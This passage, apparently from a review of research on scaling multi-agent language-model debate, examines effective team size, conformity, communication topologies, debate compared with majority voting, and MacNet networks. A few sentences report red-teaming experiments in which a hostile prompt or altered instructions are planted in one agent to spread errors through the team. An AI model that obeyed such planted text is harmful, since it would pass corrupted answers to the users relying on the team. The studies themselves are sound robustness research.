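In the main results, effective team size measures the diversity of a team's answers. It equals 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. Thirty agents that split evenly between two answers have an effective size of 2, and thirty that each give a different answer have an effective size of 30.

| Task | Condition | c | β | Effective team size at N = 30 |
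|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | First round only | 0.93 | 0 | 1.1 (from the fit) |
| | Debate | 0.85 | 0 | 1.12 |
| | Self-correction | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| | Irrelevant text | 0.65 | 0 | 1.37 |
| GSM-Hard | First round only | 0.43 | 0.25 | 4.7 (from the fit) |
| | Debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.79 |
| | Self-correction | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.10 |
| | Irrelevant text | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.44 |
| GPQA Diamond | First round only | 0.86 | 0 | 1.2 (from the fit) |
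| | Debate | 0.81 | 0 | 1.15 |
| | Self-correction | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.29 |
| | Irrelevant text | 0.53 | 0 | 1.76 |

Debate hit the hard ceiling on all three tasks. On GSM-Hard, both controls kept growing sublinearly, so reading teammates' answers seems to have stopped the growth. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, small models from Meta and Mistral, showed the same difference between debate and the controls on GSM-Hard.

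Stronger models had lower ceilings. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, c under debate was 0.96, 0.77 and 0.97 on the three tasks. Qwen3-8B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 87.2% alone on MMLU-Hard, and five copies debating had an effective size of 1.02.

### Equal accuracy at a tenth of the tokens

Debate and self-correction did not differ measurably in accuracy. With thirty agents, debate scored 57.9% on MMLU-Hard, against 58.7% for self-correction; 26.4% on GSM-Hard, against 28.2%; and 31.8% on GPQA Diamond, against 31.3%. An equivalence test showed that the gap was within five percentage points on every task. The test did not cover the irrelevant-text condition.

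Self-correction used far fewer prompt tokens than debate because its agents didn't have to read 29 other answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna report prompt tokens per effective agent. Multiplying by the number of effective agents shows that debate used about 11 times as many tokens in total on MMLU-Hard and 13 times as many on GSM-Hard. The baseline without communication therefore did about as well with a small fraction of the tokens. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, this means debate showed no gain from communication.

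On GSM-Hard, both conditions still improved greatly on the first-round score of 10%. The prompt may account for much of the improvement. It requires the final answer first, followed by an explanation of at most four lines, so the model must give a number before it has written any working. This leaves unusually many errors to correct in a second attempt, and agents that worked through each problem from the start might gain much less from revising.

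Individual agents did learn from debate. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, 8.8% of answers changed from wrong to right and only 0.5% from right to wrong. But agents also gave way to wrong majorities. On MMLU-Hard, agents with the right answer adopted a wrong majority's answer 60% of the time, while agents with a wrong answer adopted a right majority's answer 89% of the time. No voting rule can recover the right answer when all thirty agents agree on a wrong one, which happened on 48% of the GPQA questions after debate, compared with 35% after self-correction and 11% after irrelevant text.

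### Agents that never communicate also agree

On MMLU-Hard, the agreement between pairs of agents, on Bertalanič and Fortuna's correlation scale, was 0.97 before any message had been sent and 0.94 after debate. This contradicts their statement that independent samples have a correlation of zero by construction and that communication introduces the correlation. On both multiple-choice tasks, c was slightly higher for the first round than for debate, so debate didn't cause the low ceiling there and, if anything, raised it slightly.

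Copies of a model agree without influencing each other because they draw their answers from the same distribution. If a model gives one answer to a question 95% of the time and another answer 5% of the time, two copies that answer separately will match 90.5% of the time.

Random guessing looks correlated on this scale. If thirty agents each pick one of four options at random, any two will agree 25% of the time, and putting 0.25 into the formula gives an effective size of 3.6 even though the agents are independent. The entropy measure also has a limit of 4, because four options produce at most two bits. The way effective size is measured therefore guarantees a hard ceiling on multiple-choice questions. The experiment does show that the values are close to 1, well below that limit.

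GSM-Hard, where answers can be any number, gives better evidence of social influence. Agreement started at 0.51, then rose to 0.78 among agents that debated and fell to 0.42 among agents that self-corrected. Both groups revised their answers twice, so the difference is hard to explain except by the debating agents having read each other's answers.

In an appendix, the two researchers try to isolate this influence on the multiple-choice tasks. They use each question's first-round accuracy to measure its difficulty, then calculate how strongly agents' correctness is correlated after controlling for difficulty. On MMLU-Hard, the correlation is 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after irrelevant text, the order we would expect if peers influence agents' answers.

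The sizes of these numbers mean little, though, because first-round answers were so uniform that the calculation divides by about 0.011. A one-percentage-point change in how often two agents are both right therefore moves the result by about 0.9, and the team's accuracy rose by two or three points between rounds. On GSM-Hard the same calculation gave correlations above 1, which is impossible, so they left that task out.

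### One team with three effective sizes

The derivation at the start of this section used the correlation between agents' answers when scored as right or wrong, while the main results use the variety of the answers. For thirty agents on GSM-Hard, the choice of measure makes a large difference. The lower two rows of this table come from putting the published correlations into the formula.

| What is compared | Debate | Self-correction | Irrelevant text |
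|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of answers (entropy) | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Agreement between pairs | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Correlation of being right | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Most of the six effective agents under self-correction are different wrong numbers. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge this: they call the entropy measure an upper bound on free-form tasks, and when they refit the law to correctness, every condition on every task has a hard ceiling. So the crossing from sublinear growth to a ceiling is real as a statement about how answers spread out, but it doesn't extend to how often agents are right. It also explains why a team with more than three times the effective size gained less than two points of accuracy. (They attribute the similar accuracy on GSM-Hard to similar effective sizes in large teams, but 1.8 and 6.1 are not similar.)

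In their pilot on HumanEval, a programming test, effective size also depended on the measure, even for the same set of programs. Ten self-correcting agents had an effective size of 1.2 when two programs counted as the same if they passed the same checks, and 3.7 when the code itself had to match.

The correlation between agents' correctness is also a flawed measure, because it includes the difficulty that all agents share. In the invented test from the previous section, each independent agent has a 0.85 chance of being right on half of the questions and a 0.40 chance on the rest. Every agent does better on the easier half, so their scores have a correlation of 0.22 across the whole test. The formula then limits the team to the equivalent of 4.6 independent agents, although no agent has influenced any other.

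The same example shows that effective team size isn't a substitute for measuring accuracy. Effective size keeps rising, from 1 with one agent to 4.0 with 25, but the vote's accuracy peaks with three. A small effective size also isn't always a bad sign. Thirty agents that all give the right answer have an answer-level effective size of 1, so the stronger models have low ceilings on effective size partly because they answer correctly more often.

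### A good fit to a curve close to 1/N

The law fits all 44 combinations of model, task and condition with an R² (the share of variation that a curve explains) of at least 0.97 and a median of 0.999. These high values are not decisive evidence for the law, because the fits are to efficiency, N_eff/N. If effective size is a constant s, efficiency is s/N, which falls steeply as N grows, whatever the agents do. Any formula that behaves like 1/N will then fit well.

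In the HumanEval pilot, debating teams of N = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 agents had efficiencies of 0.52, 0.34, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.11 when programs were compared by the checks they passed. The curve 1/N, which has no fitted parameters, has an R² of 0.99 on these five values. The curve 1.05/N reaches 0.997, about the same as the two-parameter law.

R² also barely reflects errors in large teams, because efficiency there is close to zero and even a big relative error is tiny in absolute terms. For Llama debating on GPQA Diamond, R² is 0.992, but the fitted law gives 1.8 effective agents in a team of thirty, while the measured number was 1.2. On MMLU-Hard, Llama's effective team size fell slightly in the largest teams, a decline the fitted law can't reproduce.

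The two-parameter law is more useful where effective size grows. In the pilot, the effective size of groups of self-correcting agents, measured by comparing their code, rose from 1.5 with two agents to 3.7 with ten. The law fits this growth almost perfectly, while no curve of the form s/N fits it closely.

### Forecasts from teams of two, three and five

Bertalanič and Fortuna first check for overfitting by testing their formulas on larger, held-out team sizes. They fitted each formula to teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents, predicted effective size at 7, 10, 15, 20 and 30, and averaged the relative errors over tasks and conditions.

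| Formula | Free parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their law | 2 | 5.5% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 27.4% |
| Constant ρ (β = 0) | 1 | 8.3% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 27.4% |
| Power law | 3 | 32.2% | 40.8% | 31.6% | 38.5% |
| Logistic curve | 3 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 68.8% | 80.6% |

For teams of one model, errors of 5.5% to 11.9% are good for a sixfold extrapolation. The margin over the last two formulas is less impressive than it looks, because each has three free parameters fitted to only three points. Such a formula can fit any noise in those points and is unconstrained beyond them. Their failure also doesn't test the logistic curve that MacNet's developers proposed, because that curve describes the quality of a team's output, which is a different quantity.

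The fair comparison for the two-parameter model is the constant-correlation model, which has one parameter. Adding the second parameter reduces the error by 0.8 to 2.8 points, mostly on GSM-Hard without debate, where effective size keeps growing. An even simpler forecast, which the comparison didn't include, is that a team of thirty has the same effective size as a team of five. This would have been exactly right for Qwen2.5-7B debating on MMLU-Hard, where the measured effective size was 1.12 for both teams.

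Their other two replies are weaker. One is that the parameters shift between conditions as their theory of conformity predicts. The other is that ranking the nine combinations of task and condition by c gives the same order as ranking them by the correlation of being right. In the published numbers, the two rankings match within MMLU-Hard and within GPQA Diamond, but not across tasks. Debate on GSM-Hard has a lower c than irrelevant text on MMLU-Hard (0.57 against 0.65) but a higher correlation of being right (0.91 against 0.79).

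The worked example in the appendix is also inconsistent. It lists efficiencies of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65 for debating teams of 2, 3 and 5 on GSM-Hard, and gives c = 0.57 as the fit to them, but with that value the law gives 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31. The listed figures would also mean that five agents had an effective size of 3.3, well above the 1.8 measured for thirty. The error is probably in the write-up rather than in the fits, but readers can't use the example to check the method.

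They also forecast accuracy, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. They put effective size into a normal approximation to the majority vote:

P(vote correct) ≈ Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/N_eff))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen debates, forecasts from teams of up to five missed the accuracy of larger teams by 1.1 to 1.4 points on average. But individual accuracy hardly changed with team size and the agents mostly agreed, so a forecast of no change might have done about as well. For mixed teams on GSM-Hard, the average miss was 5.9 points. The experiments stop at thirty agents, and the two researchers advise a fresh pilot for anything larger.

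### Mixed teams against the best single model

One way to reduce the overlap between copies of a model is to use different models. Bertalanič and Fortuna built debating teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. On MMLU-Hard, c fell from 0.85 with Qwen alone to 0.54 with the mixed team. It fell from 0.57 to 0.35 on GSM-Hard and from 0.81 to 0.56 on GPQA Diamond. They conclude that, of the changes they tested, only mixing models raises the ceiling.

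Qwen was the most uniform of the three, however, and the measured effective sizes at thirty agents tell a different story. (The mixed teams answered only about 200 questions per task, so small differences may not mean much.)

| Team of 30, debate | MMLU-Hard | GSM-Hard | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Qwen | 1.12 | 1.79 | 1.15 |
| All Llama | 1.21 | 1.94 | 1.21 |
| All Ministral | 1.39 | 2.45 | 1.56 |
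| Mixed | 1.34 | 2.25 | 1.27 |

Thirty copies of Ministral gave more varied answers than the mixed team on every task. The low c for mixed teams comes from fits that match small teams well but large teams poorly. On MMLU-Hard, c = 0.54 implies 1.8 effective agents in a team of thirty, but the measured number is 1.34. Correlation evidently rose as the mixed teams grew, which the law can't represent because the fit prevents β from being negative.

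Their extension of the formula to mixed teams explains why mixing model families helps only a little. With ten agents from each of three families, the overall correlation is a weighted average, (9ρ_W + 20ρ_B)/29, of the correlation within families (ρ_W) and the correlation between them (ρ_B). On MMLU-Hard, measured by agreement between pairs, the correlation was 0.88 within families and 0.83 between them, so a Qwen agent and a Llama agent agreed almost as often as two agents from the same family. Adding more agents from the same families doesn't help either, because each one is another copy of a model the team already has.

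Different models tend to make the same mistakes even when they never communicate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. By the formula, adding more similar models could never raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli attributes little of the correlation to some items being hard for all the models, but estimates difficulty from how much human annotators disagreed, which may not reflect what models find hard.

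Correlations between errors are at least a better basis for estimating how many agents are independent than correlations between answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models classifying software were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. That estimate compares the spread of their votes with the spread expected if every package were equally likely to get a "yes". Packages that involve cryptography should get more "yes" votes, so some of the apparent redundancy comes from the models agreeing on correct answers.

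Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared mixed teams with teams of identical agents more directly. They tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the agents either voted or debated for four rounds. Sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3% when voting, while four agents drawn from different models reached 67.3%. According to the abstract, two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones, but those two differed in persona (such as "an expert mathematician") as well as model. When agents differed only in persona, it took eight to match the sixteen.

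The score for identical agents is an average over the three models, so a mixed team can beat it without beating copies of the best model. Yang and colleagues give results for each model on one benchmark, Formal Logic, so the mixed team can be compared with copies of the best model there. These are the percentages without personas.

| Agents | Best single model, vote | Mixed, vote | Best single model, debate | Mixed, debate |
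|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 34.9 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| 8 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 40.5 | 49.2 |
| 12 | 44.4 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 48.4 |
| 16 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

Four mixed agents voting beat sixteen copies of any one model by 3.2 points. The scores move in steps of 0.79 points, which implies a test of about 126 questions. The lead is therefore four questions, and a score near 50% has a standard error of more than four points. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain.

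Once every agent had a persona, mixed teams' advantage in voting almost disappeared, ranging from −1.6 to +4.0 points. In debate with personas, mixed teams led the best single model by up to 14.3 points. Much of that lead arose because debate lowered the single-model teams' scores. With eight agents, mixed debate scored 53.2%, while a plain vote among Llama agents with personas scored 52.4%.

Tests on two OpenAI models add little support. GPT-5-mini scored 0–6% without personas and 35–55% with them. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so the low scores probably come from answers the scoring program couldn't read. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 50.8% with two debating agents to 42.9% with sixteen, even with personas.

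Yang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate effective team size without an answer key. They convert each agent's full response into a vector and again use entropy to estimate how many distinct directions the vectors span. On ARC, a set of science questions, giving voting agents personas raised this count from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy by 0.2 points. Using a mix of models raised the count only to 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Personas affected how the agents wrote more than which questions the team got wrong.

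## Number of peers and number of rounds in debate

Adding an agent to one of Bertalanič and Fortuna's debating teams also gives every existing agent one more peer to read. To separate the effect of team size from that of peer count k (the number of other agents whose answers one agent sees in a round), experimenters have to vary k while holding team size fixed. They also have to vary the number of rounds independently of both.

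### The original procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li et al., 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work copies. Each agent first answers the question alone. A program then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's prompt, with an instruction to consider them and give an updated answer. This step can repeat for several rounds, and if the agents still disagree at the end, the final answer is chosen by majority vote. Instructions that make agents more stubborn produce longer debates.

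Debate among three agents over two rounds, where the first round is their independent answers, beat both a single answer and a majority vote. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose with more agents. It also rose with more rounds up to about four, then stayed level.

These curves from 2023 are weak evidence about team size, though they encouraged the view that more agents and more discussion both help. With five or more agents, the program summarised the answers before passing them on, so the kind of message changed along with team size. The baseline vote also used fewer tokens than the debate. By the token formula from the first section, if prompts and answers are of equal length, three agents debating over two rounds use as many tokens as nine separate attempts, while the vote used only three attempts.

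### Peers multiplied by rounds

Bertalanič and Fortuna derive a rule for how agreement depends on k, the number of peers each agent reads, and τ, the number of times agents revise after answering independently. The rule predicts that k and τ affect agreement only through their product, kτ, so an agent that reads two peers in each of six rounds should conform as much as one that reads four peers in each of three.

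The derivation needs three assumptions. First, an agent that doesn't hold the team's most common answer sees k randomly chosen peers, and each peer that does hold it independently converts the agent with probability α₁. Second, agents that already hold the most common answer never switch. Third, the most common answer stays the same throughout.

Suppose a share ε of the agents disagrees with the most common answer. A peer chosen at random holds that answer with probability 1 − ε, so it fails to convert a dissenter with probability 1 − α₁(1 − ε). All k peers must fail for the dissenter to hold out, which gives

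ε in the next round = ε · [1 − α₁(1 − ε)]^k

When ε is small, the bracket is close to 1 − α₁. Disagreement between pairs of agents is then about 2ε and shrinks by the same factor, (1 − α₁)^k, in each round. After τ rounds, the agreement between pairs is

ρ ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α₁)^(kτ)

where ρ₀ is the agreement before anyone communicates. If ρ₀ is 0.5 and α₁ is 0.05, a product of 12 gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.95¹², or about 0.73, for both two peers over six rounds and four peers over three.

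The approximation assumes agreement well above 0.5. From the same starting point, the full equation gives an agreement of 0.66 if every dissenter gives a different answer. How the 12 is divided between peers and rounds makes almost no difference, and even a single round with twelve peers gives 0.66.

If the rule holds, using more peers and fewer rounds reaches a given level of agreement with the fewest tokens. An agent reads 12 peer answers with either two peers over six rounds or four peers over three, but six rounds require twice as many revisions. For ten agents, the same token formula gives 130 attempts' worth of tokens for the first setting and 100 for the second.

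### The test with ten and thirty agents

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the rule with Qwen2.5-7B by comparing settings with the same product. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest agreement among those settings.

| kτ | Settings (peers × rounds) | GSM-Hard, 10 agents | GSM-Hard, 30 agents | MMLU-Hard, 10 agents | MMLU-Hard, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1×2, 2×1 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.46–0.53 | 0.89–0.97 | 0.88–0.97 |
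| 4 | 1×4, 2×2, 4×1 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.84–0.97 |
| 6 | 1×6, 2×3 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.84–0.87 |
| 8 | 2×4, 4×2 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.86–0.89 |
| 12 | 2×6, 4×3 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.85–0.87 |

At a product of 12, the settings differ by less than 0.04 on GSM-Hard and by about 0.015 on MMLU-Hard. They also match more closely on questions where agents mostly agreed at the start, as the derivation would suggest. For ten agents on GSM-Hard, excluding single-round settings, the median difference was 0.027 on questions with high initial agreement and 0.079 on those with low agreement.

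The approximation fits single-round settings poorly. With ten agents on MMLU-Hard, four peers for one round gave an agreement of 0.97, while the settings with fewer peers and more rounds gave 0.86 to 0.89. The two researchers attribute the poor fit to terms that the approximation leaves out, but those terms are tiny at an agreement of 0.97 and have little effect in the full equation even at 0.5.

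A simpler explanation may be that the "single-round" results are the agents' independent answers. Agreement on MMLU-Hard was about 0.97 before any communication, and the paper numbers the rounds from 1 to 6 in one place and from 0 to 5 in another. If that explanation is right, every round count in the table is one too high, and the settings don't have equal products of peers and rounds. Two peers over six rounds would really be two over five, a product of 10, and four over three would be four over two, a product of 8.

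Whichever numbering is right, agreement on MMLU-Hard fell once agents began to revise. The formula can't produce a fall because it assumes that no agent abandons the most common answer. In the dense debates on GSM-Hard, only 54% to 63% of agents that initially gave the most common answer still gave it after two revisions, depending on team size. On the two multiple-choice tests, 85% to 91% did.

Team size also affects agreement, although the formula predicts the same agreement in small and large teams when k and τ are the same. On GSM-Hard, when the product of k and τ was 12, agreement averaged about 0.06 lower with thirty agents than with ten. Changing k and τ while keeping their product at 12 changed agreement by less than 0.04.

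The matched settings only go up to four peers, so they don't test the rule for dense teams. Published figures from the full debates allow a rough check. On GSM-Hard, agents with a minority answer switched to the most common first-round answer 25% of the time when they had four peers. If each peer has an independent chance of converting them, and the common answer is about as popular at each team size, nine peers should convert 48% and 29 peers 88%, but the measured rates were 34% and 41%. Extra peers evidently repeat much of what an agent has already read, so each adds less than the one before.

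Peers still have a strong effect. On GSM-Hard, just 2% to 3% of agents with a minority answer switched to the common one when they saw only their own previous output. The kτ rule is a reasonable first approximation for a few peers and several rounds, but it can't predict the results of a dense debate from those of a sparse one.

### Debates with fewer edges

If additional peers mostly repeat one another, removing some should save tokens without reducing accuracy much. Li, Du and colleagues tested this with six agents in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024). Within each graph, every agent had the same number of neighbours, which ranged across graphs from five (all the other agents) to two (a ring). They describe each graph by its density, the number of edges divided by the maximum possible, which gives 1, 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5.

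All four graphs started from the same first-round answers, so chance differences in those answers could not favour one graph. The table gives percentage accuracy on algebra problems from MATH, on GSM8K, and on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images. GPT-3.5 answered the text problems and GPT-4o answered the image problems. The savings are in input tokens for the text problems and total tokens for MathVista.

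| Method | MATH algebra | GSM8K | MathVista | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 60.0 | 80.0 | 53.0 | |
| Debate, 5 peers | 64.0 | 84.5 | 58.2 | baseline |
| Debate, 4 peers | 67.5 | 83.5 | 57.8 | 9–15% |
| Debate, 3 peers | 63.0 | 86.5 | 55.4 | 20–29% |
| Debate, 2 peers | 66.0 | 84.5 | 59.4 | 33–44% |

Showing each agent fewer peer responses reliably saves input tokens because it shortens the prompt. On the algebra problems, removing one peer from an agent's prompt cut input tokens by about 14% of the full-debate total. Removing three of the five peers cut them by 41.5% rather than 60% because the prompt still contained the question and instructions.

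The accuracy figures are much less certain. Each score comes from 100 questions, and the best number of peers is four on one test, three on another and two on the third. The published error margins, mostly one or two points, cover variation between runs but not variation from the choice of questions. Li and colleagues say that sparse debate is comparable or better, but the results give good support only for "comparable".

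A larger test, with 500 examples, suggests the same. Mistral 7B judged which of two replies people had found more helpful. It matched the human choice 65.5% of the time with five peers and 66.6% with two, and the two-peer setup used less than half as many input tokens.

### Why expected correctness might not change

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that exchanging answers doesn't by itself make an agent more likely to be right. They model an agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, then adds to the weights of the answers it sees.

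A simplified version with two possible answers shows why accuracy doesn't improve on average. Five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. After everyone has answered, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. On average three of the five answers are right, so the new weights average 6 and 4, and the average chance of being right is still 60%.

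The chance of a correct answer changes within individual debates. It rises to 80% if all five first answers are right and drops to 30% if all are wrong. These changes cancel out over many questions, regardless of the number of agents or rounds. Mathematicians call this a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value.

This kind of debate can even make a majority vote less accurate. When five independent agents each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, it is right 66.7% of the time, because the agents have all learned from the same five answers and now tend to be wrong together.

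The conclusion assumes that agents start from the same belief and count peers' answers without assessing the reasoning behind them. If a correct argument is more convincing than a flawed one, beliefs will drift towards the truth. Choi and colleagues tested their account on seven benchmarks and found that voting explained most of the gains usually credited to debate. Debate worked better when they altered the agents' updates to favour corrections.

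There is evidence that agents respond more to right answers than to wrong ones. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's ten-agent debates on GSM-Hard, agents with a wrong answer adopted a correct majority's answer 79% of the time, while agents with the right answer adopted a wrong majority's answer 24% of the time. The effect also appeared on MMLU-Hard but was weaker.

Debate can raise the accuracy of individual agents without improving the team's majority vote. Suppose 60% of the agents in a large team answer one question correctly and 40% answer another correctly. At the GSM-Hard rates, one round of debate changes these shares to 91.6% and 30.4%. Average accuracy per agent rises from 50% to 61%, but the majority vote is still right on the first question and wrong on the second. In this example, debate improves on a single agent but not on a majority vote taken without debate.

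The asymmetry also doesn't prove that peers caused the improvement. Agents that revised alone improved on GSM-Hard by as much as those that debated, so a second attempt could explain all of it. Debate can beat a majority vote only if a correct minority persuades an incorrect majority, and the published conversion rates cover only agents that switched to the majority's answer.

### Errors and corrections use the same channels

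Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how one agent's answer affects the others. They gave six GPT-3.5 agents different roles and arranged them in graphs ranging from a chain to a complete graph. In each round, the agents answered in a fixed order, and each read the outputs of the neighbours that had answered before it. In an ordinary debate, all agents revise at once.

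For 500 questions the team had answered correctly, they altered one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer, and recorded whether the team's answer became wrong. For 500 questions the team had got wrong, they gave one agent the right answer and recorded whether the team corrected its answer. They scored the graph by dividing each agent's result by the square root of its number of neighbours, then averaging over agents.

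Both the wrong answer and the right answer had the most effect in the complete graph. The chain's score was up to 19% lower than the complete graph's for the wrong answer, and the complete graph's score was 10.5% higher than the chain's for the right answer. Adding an edge therefore increases the effect of both errors and corrections.

The scoring rule probably understates both differences, because it gives less weight to well-connected agents. The average weight is 0.80 in a six-agent chain and 0.45 in a complete graph. If the percentages are relative changes and all agents are equally influential, a planted error overturned the team's answer less than half as often in the chain as in the complete graph, and a planted correction fixed a wrong one about half as often. However, the score also counts any answers that would have changed on a rerun without the intervention.

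The balance between the two effects depends on how often agents are initially right. Shen and colleagues report that graphs of intermediate density were the most accurate overall. They recommend many connections around reliable agents and few around unreliable ones, which is hard to arrange for a new question. Two existing edge-pruning methods produced graphs that did no better than random graphs of moderate density. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) examines whether designed graphs have any clear advantage over random selection of peers when the debate is otherwise the same.

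Sparse graphs aren't always safer. In a separate test with GPT-4o, Shen and colleagues put a hostile prompt into one agent, and performance fell by up to 11.8% in chains and trees. This seems to conflict with the finding that chains resist errors. The results may differ because the first experiment averages over agents in different positions, and because later agents in a chain have no second source to compare with a corrupted message that reaches them.

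They also varied team size, using 1,000 MMLU questions and GPT-3.5.

| Agents | Chain, accuracy | Complete graph, accuracy | Chain, cost | Complete graph, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.3% | 61.8% | $4.18 | $5.78 |
| 7 | 64.6% | 62.2% | $10.04 | $14.49 |
| 9 | 65.1% | 62.7% | $15.38 | $31.67 |

Adding four agents raised the score by 1.7 points in the chain and 0.9 in the complete graph, while costs rose 3.7-fold and 5.5-fold. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so both gains could be due to chance, and three team sizes are far too few to show how the score changes with team size. Choosing which agents to connect had a larger effect. With a graph that the researchers' own method learned to fit to each question, five agents scored 65.5%, slightly above the score of nine agents in a chain, at a cost of $4.36.

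Errors can spread even when the agents that make them are outnumbered. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates between models of different ability. Accuracy sometimes fell over successive rounds, including when stronger models were the majority. Agents often gave up correct answers after reading a peer's reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments rather than challenge them.

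Li and colleagues reported more favourable results for mixed teams. Weaker models improved when they debated with stronger ones, and teams did better when the stronger models had the best-connected positions. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because weak agents can improve even if the strong agents that read their answers get worse. The strong agents' losses matter more to someone who could use the strongest model alone.

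### Where debate has beaten a vote

In the same six-agent experiments, fully connected debate scored higher than self-consistency in all seven of Li and colleagues' comparisons. It led by 4 to 5 points on the three mathematical tests and by 0.5 to 2.9 points in judging which replies people preferred. This is some of the most consistent evidence for debate, and seven results in one direction are hard to attribute to chance, even with small samples.

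By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, debate's lead over the vote can't be credited to communication, because the vote used fewer tokens. Debating agents could also revise their answers, and the comparison had no control group that revised without seeing peers, so revision alone might explain the lead.

Shen and colleagues report a similar lead for debate with GPT-4o, with an average of 87.5% over six benchmarks against 83.9% for self-consistency. But on GSM8K, where debate led by almost ten points, self-consistency scored only 81.6%, lower than the 86.5% for a single answer with written-out reasoning. Voting rarely lowers accuracy that much on school maths, so the self-consistency baseline may have been poorly implemented.

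A better comparison gives single agents an effective way to use extra computation. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics and for safety, measured by whether models resist harmful requests. In mathematics, debate had only a limited advantage. It became more useful as problems got harder and models got weaker, and mixing different agents added little.

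That pattern is plausible if debate works by exposing mistakes that another agent can recognise. Strong models on easy problems leave few such mistakes, whereas weak models on hard ones leave many, and in mathematics a reader can often check a step without having found it first. It also means that a gain measured on one model may disappear when a developer moves to a better one. (Tasks that give each agent different information are a separate case, because there agents have to communicate before any of them can know the answer.)

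In the safety tests, revising together could make agents more vulnerable to attack. Teams with varied agents did better, and the share of successful attacks fell gradually over the rounds.

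## Chains, stars, trees and meshes with up to 64 nodes

None of the debates described so far had more than thirty agents. Chen Qian, Zihao Xie and colleagues tested their system, MacNet, on networks of up to 64 nodes, the densest of which had over two thousand agents. In *Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a 2024 preprint revised for the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they concluded that the quality of a team's work follows a logistic curve as the network grows.

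### Actors on nodes, critics on edges

MacNet's agents improve a draft rather than argue about an answer. The draft can be a multiple-choice answer, a piece of writing or a whole program. Each node has an actor and each edge has a critic. For an edge from node A to node B, the actor at A gives its draft to the critic, the critic replies with suggestions, and the actor at B writes a new version. Two neighbouring agents can go back and forth up to three times.

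Every edge points one way and the network has no loops, so a draft never returns to an agent that has already worked on it. The agents work in topological order, meaning a node starts only after every node with an edge leading to it has finished. A node with several outgoing edges sends a copy of its draft to each of the next nodes. When a node has several incoming edges, its actor first merges the drafts and tries to keep the strengths of each. If the network has several end points, MacNet adds a final node that merges their drafts into one.

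In a MacNet mesh, every pair of nodes has an edge, but unlike in a debate mesh, drafts travel only from the earlier node to the later one. The last of 64 nodes receives a draft directly from the first, but it cannot start until all 63 nodes before it have finished. The mesh therefore needs as many sequential steps as a chain of the same size, even though its diameter is 1.

### 127 or 2,080 agents from 64 nodes

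Because critics count as agents, two networks with the same number of nodes can have very different team sizes. A chain of n nodes has 2n − 1 agents, and a mesh has n(n + 1)/2.

| Nodes | Agents in a chain | Edges in a mesh | Agents in a mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 15 | 28 | 36 |
| 16 | 31 | 120 | 136 |
| 32 | 63 | 496 | 528 |
| 64 | 127 | 2,016 | 2,080 |

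The claim of over a thousand agents thus applies only to dense networks. A mesh passes a thousand agents at 45 nodes, while a chain would need 501 nodes. Stars and trees have as many edges as chains, but their branches end separately, so they also need the merging node. If the edges to that node have critics too, a 64-node star has 191 agents.

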